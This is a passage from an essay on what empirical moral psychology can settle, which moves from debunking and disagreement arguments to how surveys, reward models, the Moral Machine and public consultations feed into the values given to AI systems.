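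This is convincing if a feeling that something is wrong is never evidence that it is wrong. But many philosophers give such intuitions some weight even when they can't explain them, much as a court gives weight to a witness. Discovering that someone bribed the witness doesn't show that the testimony is false, but it removes a reason to believe it. Greene's account could matter in the same way to people whose only reason to condemn the couple is that what the couple did feels wrong. It doesn't affect other arguments, such as the argument that permitting incest between adults would damage families.

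Debunking arguments can also undermine more than they are meant to. Evolution presumably shaped our consequentialist intuitions and our ability to do mathematics too, so Berker rejects any argument that dismisses deontological intuitions just because they evolved. Richard Joyce accepts the broader conclusion that evolution leaves all our moral judgments unjustified. He tries to exempt mathematics by arguing that moral judgments, unlike mathematical ones, could have helped our ancestors to reproduce without being true. But this argument undermines the judgment that cruelty is wrong as much as the judgment that incest is wrong, so it can't help us choose between values.

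The empirical premise may also be false. Daniel Kelly argues that disgust evolved to protect people from poisons and parasites, and only later came to mark the boundaries between groups, so it is no guide to right and wrong. If he is right, we have reason to doubt many judgments about purity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, many experiments in which a dirty or smelly room seemed to make people's moral judgments harsher have failed to replicate. People who are more easily disgusted do judge more harshly, but this correlation doesn't show that disgust causes their judgments. We need evidence that it does before we discount a judgment on those grounds.

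### The argument from disagreement

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In 1977 the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued against it from the variety of moral codes. His argument can be set out like this:

1. People and societies disagree widely and persistently about right and wrong.
2. The best explanation is that their judgments reflect different ways of life, rather than mostly distorted perceptions of objective values.
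3. If we don't need objective values to explain people's judgments, we have no good reason to believe in them.
4. So we have no good reason to believe in objective values.

The first premise is empirical, the second is partly empirical because evidence can rule out competing explanations, and the third is philosophical. Realists usually attack the second, arguing that many disagreements arise because people hold different beliefs about nonmoral facts, reason badly, or favour their own side. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias call these *defusing explanations* because they suggest that a dispute isn't fundamentally moral. Turiel's reply to Shweder, that people in Bhubaneswar see harm to the dead where Americans see none, is an example.

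Herodotus tells a story that seems to support Mackie. King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, and they said that nothing would. He then asked some Indians what would persuade them to burn theirs, and they cried out in horror. But perhaps both groups shared the value that a son must honour his father, and disagreed only about which treatment of the body does so.

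Richard Brandt, who did fieldwork in a Native American community partly to investigate relativism, warned that a list of differing opinions can't settle this question. Researchers need to find people who agree on the relevant facts and still disagree morally. Haidt's results from Recife come close to such a case, because the two social classes reported harm about equally often but differed greatly in how often they condemned a custom. But Haidt's interviewers didn't ask about every fact that might matter, such as what God commands or what happens to a society that tolerates such customs.

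A weakness of the realists' reply is that they can attribute almost any disagreement to prejudice or a lack of imagination if they don't have to say in advance what would count as either. A realist who explains the class difference in Recife this way should be able to show which class is prejudiced without appealing to the disputed judgment.

Disagreement may also be less extensive than philosophers suppose. Oliver Curry and colleagues (2019) examined the anthropological record for attitudes to behaviour that solves recurrent problems of cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they found that societies from small bands of hunter-gatherers to industrial democracies regard such behaviour as good or neutral, never as bad. This counts only slightly against the first premise, because people who agree that it is good to help relatives and good to be fair may still disagree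 about whether to hire a cousin over a better-qualified stranger. The agreement also isn't evidence for realism, because groups that cooperate would probably approve of cooperation whether or not there are objective values.

Even if Mackie's argument succeeds, it doesn't show what the people of Bhubaneswar ought to value. To conclude from it, as some people do, that we should tolerate other societies' customs, we need a further moral premise in favour of tolerance. On Mackie's view, that premise wouldn't be objectively true either.

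### Considered judgments and public surveys

John Rawls described a method in which people's actual judgments help justify moral principles. We begin with our *considered judgments*, those we make calmly, knowing the facts and having nothing to gain, and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, we revise whichever we have less reason to keep, and continue until our principles and judgments fit together. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*. In the *wide* version, they must also fit with what we know about the world, including where our judgments come from.

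Suppose two equally drunk people drive home along the same road, and one of them hits a child. Many of us judge that driver to be more negligent. Most of us also accept the principle that two people who take the same risk are equally negligent. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery (2019) found that people judge the unlucky driver more harshly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely an event was once we know it happened. That gives us a reason to keep the principle and give up the judgment that the unlucky driver was more negligent.

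Applied to the judgments of the public, the argument would be:

1. Having thought carefully about X in good conditions, most people judge that it is wrong.
2. Judgments that people make in good conditions deserve some initial trust.
3. The judgment that X is wrong fits better than its denial with the principles and other beliefs that we have reason to accept.
4. We are justified in believing what fits best in this way.
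5. So we are justified in believing that X is wrong.

Only the first premise is wholly empirical. The third depends partly on facts and partly on how well the principles stand up to argument, while the second and fourth are philosophical claims about justification.

In 2021, Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed an approach of this kind for public policy, called *collective reflective equilibrium in practice*. Data on public attitudes are one input to deliberation aimed at coherence between those attitudes and competing ethical principles. Policymakers may disregard some of the attitudes, so the majority view doesn't automatically determine policy. Public attitudes have more influence where reasonable people disagree than where ethicists broadly agree.

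A person seeking reflective equilibrium has reason to consider other people's judgments, because they may show that the person has overlooked something. A government has an additional reason to consult them, because it should be able to justify its policies to the people who must live under them. This second reason can favour following public opinion on some matters even if the public is mistaken, so it supports a conclusion about how to govern rather than about what is right.

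The first premise is often false. Surveys usually collect quick reactions. In Kelly's study of whipping and spanking, the answers often depended on which story people read first. Baron and Leshner found that fewer people insisted on an absolute prohibition after trying to think of counterexamples. Researchers would have to give participants the facts, the main arguments and time to think before treating their answers as considered judgments.

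The second premise is the hardest to defend. A slaveholder could think calmly and make his judgments perfectly coherent, but if his starting points are bad enough, coherence won't correct them. Peter Singer similarly argues that if many of our intuitions have causes that make them unreliable, we shouldn't build a theory to fit them. Berker notes Folke Tersman's reply that wide reflective equilibrium can take this unreliability into account. That seems right, since our beliefs must also fit Singer's evidence. The reply doesn't fully answer the worry about the slaveholder, because the method may give him no reason to doubt his starting points. But any other method, including Singer's, must also start from some moral judgment.

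### What people can understand and follow

Findings about human psychology can also limit which norms it makes sense to impose. The argument relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can":

1. If people ought to follow a norm, they are able to follow it.
2. People are unable to follow norm N.
3. So it isn't true that people ought to follow N.

Premise 2 is empirical and premise 1 is not. The argument is valid, but it can only rule out norms, not establish them. For example, nearly everyone in Bhubaneswar can abstain from fish, but that is no reason to think that widows ought to.

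The argument usually fails at premise 2, because most studies measure what people do, not what they are able to do. In a 1972 experiment, Alice Isen and Paula Levin found that people were much more likely to help a stranger if they had just found a coin in a public telephone. Critics of virtue ethics use results like this to argue that few people have stable traits such as compassion, so it may be unrealistic to tell people to acquire them. But the people who found no coin were still able to help. Some defenders of virtue reply that virtue is extremely rare but still a useful ideal, and others dispute what the experiments show.

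It can also be too hard to tell what a norm requires. For example, nobody can work out which act would produce the most happiness over all future time. A consequentialist can accept this and still say that an act is right because it produces the most happiness. On this view, people should live by simpler rules that usually have good results, such as keeping their promises. So the evidence bears more on which rules to teach than on what makes acts right.

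A more modest argument applies to rules that a community teaches or enforces, and it doesn't require that anyone be unable to follow them. If people would usually misunderstand a rule, or give up on it after a week, and a simpler one would achieve nearly as much, the community should choose the simpler one. This argument combines an empirical prediction about what people would do with a nonempirical claim that the prediction is a good reason to choose one rule over another. The second claim can fail when what the stricter rule protects is important enough. A legislator in a slaveholding society could have correctly predicted that most owners would evade a ban on slavery, but that would have been a reason to enforce the ban rather than settle for a milder rule.

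## What can these findings settle about the values given to AI systems?

Suppose a widow in Bhubaneswar asks a chatbot for a fish curry recipe. The chatbot could give her only the recipe, or it could add that many people in her town think widows shouldn't eat fish. Either way, the company that built it has decided, perhaps without noticing, whose judgment of the meal should count. Value specification means making such decisions deliberately and in advance.

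The company can use a survey to learn what people think of the meal. To turn the survey into an instruction, it must also make choices that the survey can't settle: whom to ask, what to ask them, how to describe the act, how to combine the answers and how much authority to give the result.

### From a survey to an instruction

People sampled in Hyde Park would see nothing wrong with the recipe, but people sampled in Bhubaneswar would object. Developers often don't say whose values they mean. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on *value alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and found that 91% named no particular group whose values the system should follow. One team was more candid and wrote that it had fitted the language model GPT-3 to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

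The wording of a question can change the result even if the sample stays the same. In a survey by Buchtel and colleagues, more Beijing students called spitting in the street immoral than called killing immoral. A developer who read these answers as a ranking would build a system that treated spitting as worse than killing. But people in Shenyang firmly condemned harmful acts when the questions avoided the word "moral". The usual Chinese translation of that word brings to mind a different range of acts than the English word does.

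People's answers also depend on what they know about other people's views. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Each of 2,159 participants judged two of the dilemmas. Some then saw how the forum's users had voted, without any of their arguments, and everyone judged again. Among people who saw only the votes, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning that the participant switched sides or became less confident, compared with 5.3% among people who learned nothing about other users' views. Most judgments did not weaken, but a developer still has to decide whether to use people's first answers or the ones they give after learning that others disagree.

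Asking about abstract values avoids some of these problems but creates another, because people connect the same value with different acts. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A chatbot instructed to be helpful might hand over the answers, refuse so that the student learns something, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. Even if everyone surveyed gave helpfulness the highest rating, the developer wouldn't know which response to choose.

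### Eighty in one group and twenty in the other

If researchers asked 100 people in each of two groups whether an act is immoral, and 80 people in group A and 20 in group B said yes, the pooled figure would be 50%. That figure would be correct, but it would describe neither group, and it would be the same if both groups were evenly split.

Pooling has practical consequences in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way of training chatbots. People compare two replies and choose the better one. A separate program, the *reward model*, learns to give each reply a score that predicts these choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. A standard version assumes that

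share choosing reply 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two scores. It follows that the gap between the scores, *r*₁ − *r*₂, is the natural logarithm of the share choosing reply 1 divided by the share choosing reply 2. Suppose that everyone who calls the act immoral chooses a reply that advises against it (reply 1), and that everyone else chooses a reply that just helps the user do it (reply 2).

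| Who compares the replies (invented numbers) | Share choosing the advice against the act | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people from group A | 80% | +1.39 |
| 100 people from group B | 20% | −1.39 |
| 100 people from each group | 50% | 0 |
| 150 people from A and 50 from B | 65% | +0.62 |

With equal numbers from each group, the reward model gives the replies equal scores, although none of the 200 people thought they were equally good. If the developers instead recruit three-quarters of their raters from group A, the chatbot learns to advise against the act without any change in people's views.

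The developers could instead have the chatbot answer each group differently. Then 160 of the 200 people would get the reply they chose, compared with 100 if everybody got the same one, though 20 people in each group would still get a reply they rejected. These numbers don't show that separate answers are better, because someone has to judge which disagreements a system should accommodate. Separate answers may be a sensible compromise if the act is eating fish. But if the act is beating a child, it hardly matters that most of the adults in group B see nothing wrong with it, because a child in that group has as much at stake as a child in group A.

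### Forty million decisions about car crashes

The Moral Machine is a website that asked people how a self-driving car should behave when it can't avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In one scenario, the car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills three elderly people crossing against the signal, and if it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. Users clicked on the outcome they preferred in each of 13 scenarios per session.

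The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of victims and their age, sex and social status. For each factor, they calculated how much more likely users were to spare one kind of character than the other, averaging over everything else in the scenario. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old, so when users had to choose between them, they saved the young about three times in four. Users also strongly preferred to save humans over animals and more lives over fewer, and had weaker preferences for women over men and for executives over homeless people.

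Awad and colleagues then clustered the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by their nine scores, using the same kind of method that Levine and colleagues applied to norms. This produced a Western cluster that includes North America and much of Europe, an Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern cluster made up largely of Latin American countries. Among the 492,921 users who also answered questions about themselves, differences in age, education, sex, income, politics and religion changed the strength of preferences but never reversed one. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women. Pooling these users is therefore less misleading than pooling groups A and B.

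In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed rules for self-driving cars that prohibited any distinction between victims based on personal features such as age. Users of the Moral Machine strongly disagreed. Awad and colleagues said that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but that those who gave children no special status would have to explain why and prepare for a backlash when a car killed a child. On this view, governments can use the survey to predict how people will react, but not to decide whom a car should save.

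The survey has weaknesses even as a forecast. People chose to visit the site, and nearly a fifth came from a single country, while some of the 130 countries had barely a hundred respondents. The scenarios offered only two outcomes, so someone who agreed with the commission that age shouldn't matter had no way to say so. If they saved the child just to break a tie, they added to the apparent preference for the young. Users also said only which outcome they preferred, not whether it would be wrong for a car to do otherwise.

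In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) also criticize researchers who use the Moral Machine to evaluate AI systems. They argue that a system that matches people's choices has reproduced what those people value, but hasn't shown that it can identify or apply a principle that would justify the choices.

### What two companies asked the public

OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how the company wants its models to behave. According to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the first draft drew on documentation that OpenAI already used and on its research and experience in designing model behaviour. The company later gathered public input in pilot studies with around 1,000 people, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, and said that it wanted to consider much broader input in future.

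In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec. According to *Collective alignment* (2025), they largely agreed with the document, and the company changed parts of it in response to the disagreements. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI will keep revising the document as it learns from public feedback and from the use of its models.

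This is a consultation rather than a vote, since the company drafts the document and decides which objections to accept. A consultation can reveal mistakes the drafters missed, and the company can still reject a popular but unfair suggestion. But broad agreement with the document is weaker support than it seems, because it may hide groups that disagree sharply, as the pooled figure for groups A and B does, and because people reacting to a draft may not think of what it leaves out.

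Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, trains its models partly on written principles that it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to have about 1,000 Americans suggest principles and vote on them, and then trained an experimental model on the result. Edelman and colleagues object that this process yields statements such as "The AI should be fun", which they think nobody can apply consistently across situations. The exercise was one way to decide whose principles to use, but people could still disagree about what those principles require.

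### Preferences in place of values

A record of someone choosing one reply over another is a record of a preference. Smart and colleagues argue that alignment researchers have learned from economics to treat such preferences as if they were values. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, and model people as maximising a *utility function*, which scores every outcome by how much a person wants it.

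Smart and colleagues found that 79% of the papers they reviewed neither defined nor described values. Even so, 90% treated values as measurable, 82% used preferences to stand for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Only 3% included the "thick" descriptions that Smart and colleagues recommend, which explain what a value means to the people who live by it.

Their complaint fits what psychologists have found. One rater may reject a reply because it is long-winded, and another because it insults a religious minority. Both made the same choice, but only the second is likely to think everyone else should make it too. Van Bavel and colleagues found a similar difference between moral and pragmatic ratings of the same acts. A list of choices doesn't show whether each one was made on moral or pragmatic grounds, so it loses the difference that questions about moral conviction and authority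 are meant to detect.

The percentages are less reliable than the complaint. Smart and colleagues began with four influential papers, mostly about training on human feedback, and chose the rest from papers that cited them. Papers chosen this way were likely to involve preferences and rewards, and the reviewers themselves say that the figure for utility maximisation is not surprising. They also often disagreed about how to classify a paper. Two reviewers gave the same answer 75% of the time about whether a paper defined values, but they scored only 0.22 on a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

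A more basic objection is that researchers can use a method without believing that it describes human beings. A teacher who marks essays out of 20 doesn't have to think that literary merit is a number. Smart and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they say that anyone who aligns models by optimising preferences is committed to the view that values are individual, static and reducible to a single dimension. They also call Schwartz's theory ultimately monistic, because it says that people resolve conflicts between values by ranking them. But someone can rank security above pleasure without thinking that pleasure is good only because it makes them secure.

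A chatbot's training depends on the scores, so whatever they leave out can't guide it, whether or not the researchers think that scores capture everything people value.

### Could a fixed list of values be enough?

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed specification, however good its theory of value, will be enough to guide powerful autonomous systems. He accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under human supervision.

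Hume argued that facts about what is do not by themselves establish what ought to be. When someone picks one of two replies, the record is the same whether they were expressing a deep ethical commitment, following a whim or misunderstanding the options.

His second reason comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no way of scoring outcomes can be the correct one. Developers can keep several goals separate instead of adding them up, but the system must eventually act, and it then needs some way to choose between the goals.

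The last reason is that AI systems change the world they act in, which can make it unclear how words in their instructions apply. Suppose an assistant must get a user's consent before doing anything important. Over the years, the user grows attached to the assistant and approves things they would otherwise have refused. Whoever wrote the instruction had no reason to say whether such approval counts as consent.

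Spizzirri thinks these problems make one another harder to solve. For example, developers who keep liberty and safety as separate goals still need to know how to weigh them in a particular case, and because of Hume's gap, they can't learn this from data about people's choices. He also considers the reply that there are objective moral facts, which developers might find in the data. He answers that they would still need some way to tell whether they had found those facts or only the biases of the people they asked.

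He doesn't think retraining a system on new data every month is enough either, because it only replaces one fixed target with another. He wants an "open" specification, in which the system revises its values, and the concepts it uses to understand them, as it continually interacts with people and encounters the consequences of its actions.

But contact with people only gives the system more facts about what they say and do, so an open specification faces Hume's gap as well. Spizzirri concedes this, and claims only that an open system's mistakes need not become permanent. Whether they do depends on who corrects the system, since people can introduce their own mistakes. He also underrates one advantage of a fixed document, that outsiders can read it, object to it and check whether the system obeys it. He admits that an open specification would be at least as hard to check, and that its values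 might drift or fall under somebody's influence.

Developers can bridge Hume's gap by supplying a moral premise and defending it, as the German commission did when it ruled out distinctions by age. Data can then help them apply the premise, for instance by showing whether a car's software protects some people better than others.

### Fixing the structure and leaving the content open

Edelman and colleagues want to keep specifications but build them from something other than preferences or plain text. They argue that preferences mix values with addictions, fads and social pressure, and contain no reasons. Text can contain reasons, but a sentence such as "be helpful" has no structure that specifies how helpfulness relates to honesty or learning.

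They propose *thick models of value*, which place conditions on what may count as a value without specifying which values anyone should hold. They compare these models to a grammar, which determines what counts as a sentence but not what people say. A model might require that a value be part of living well rather than a means to something else, or that a new value correct a mistake or omission in the one it replaces.

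In one method of this kind, by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model interviews people about how ChatGPT should respond to, for example, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model helps them work out what they would attend to in choosing their words, such as whether the words are kind or supportive, and these criteria become the values in the specification. It does not ask what ChatGPT should recommend, which would divide people into two camps, or ask for principles, which would lead many to offer slogans such as "pro-life".

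People may agree on such criteria only because the method leaves out what they disagree about. Two participants can both want a compassionate reply, while one thinks compassion means telling the girl where to find a clinic and the other that it means talking her out of going. Hanel and colleagues found the same kind of difference between people in Brazil and Britain, who linked a single behaviour to different values.

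The structure isn't neutral about content either. Edelman and colleagues say one version would exclude acquiring wealth because it is merely a means, but Schwartz included wealth in his list of values. They also criticise economists who try to remove the effects of addiction from people's preferences, since deciding what to remove requires a view of what is good for people. A model that separates love from addiction needs such a view too. They could reply that they at least state their assumptions openly, so others can challenge them. They describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical".

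### What is appropriate here?

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) doubt that AI systems should aim at shared values. They think the members of a society will always want different things, but live together because they have ways of preventing and settling conflicts. One of these is a shared sense of what is appropriate in a given setting, which people maintain by showing approval and disapproval.

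On this approach, a developer asks what people expect of someone in the system's position. An assistant that writes comedy should behave differently from one that teaches, and a fantasy game can include violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten. This fits the evidence from 90 societies that people find the same behaviour more acceptable in some situations than in others. Developers also don't have to decide which norms are moral, a question psychologists and philosophers still disagree about.

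A community can approve of terrible things. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good. In a slaveholding town, an assistant that followed local expectations would have helped to catch runaways. A defender could say that their theory is about how people can live together, and that slavery was not a way of living together because the enslaved never accepted it. But this defence requires a rule about whose acceptance matters, and the town's patterns of approval can't provide one.

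Even when less is at stake, a developer has to decide which community's norms apply. The widow in Bhubaneswar may have neighbours who disapprove of the recipe she wants and a daughter in Chicago who would send it to her, and she is using a product made by a company in California.

### Testing what a model has learned

Researchers have also given moral psychology questionnaires to language models. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models from six companies rate 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less harshly. For most of the companies, larger and more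 capable models were further from the American average. Developers have since replaced these models, and the newer ones may differ.

Kirgis calls this trend possibly concerning, but asks whether matching the average should be the goal. A model that gives loyalty less weight than most Americans do is wrong only if most Americans are right about loyalty, or if its developers promised to represent them. The questionnaire can measure how far the model's answers are from the average, but not whether the model or the public should change.

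Language models can also help test whether judging by moral standards requires separate machinery from judging by other standards. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied 14 fairly small models whose inner workings anyone can examine. In each model they identified ten attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) that influenced whether it completed a phrase like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". These heads contributed about as much when the models judged conduct as unwise or rude, or work as ugly or badly reasoned. Yet when prompted to say what kind of matter a phrase concerned, the models gave the highest probability to the human annotators' choice of standard 81–92% of the time. So these models can tell moral standards from others, although they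 apply both with largely the same components. The researchers did not test, as Turiel's interviews would, whether the models treat moral rules as independent of authority, and much larger models may work differently.

Kierans and colleagues think that most tests of AI moral reasoning confuse two tasks. The first is to predict how a population's judgments on a moral question would be distributed. The second is to use an ethical theory to reach a judgment and justify it from the theory's principles and the morally relevant features of the case. A model that correctly predicts that 80% of group A and 20% of group B would make a given judgment has done the first task without giving any reasons. Another model might argue validly from a theory to a conclusion that most people in both groups reject.

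Kierans and colleagues say the confusion arises when researchers use a questionnaire about moral foundations as evidence of good reasoning. A high score for care shows that a model treats harm as relevant, but it doesn't show what the model would conclude from that. A utilitarian would add up the harms to everyone affected, whereas a follower of Kant would refuse to use one person merely as a means, whatever the total. They therefore want experts to write down what each major theory implies, so that researchers can check a model's reasoning against it.

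This would make the tests better at measuring reasoning, but a valid argument from a moral theory justifies its conclusion only if the theory is right. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant must advise which of two patients should get the last bed. It could give a valid utilitarian argument for one patient and a valid Kantian argument for the other, and get full marks for both, but the hospital would still have to decide which argument to act on.
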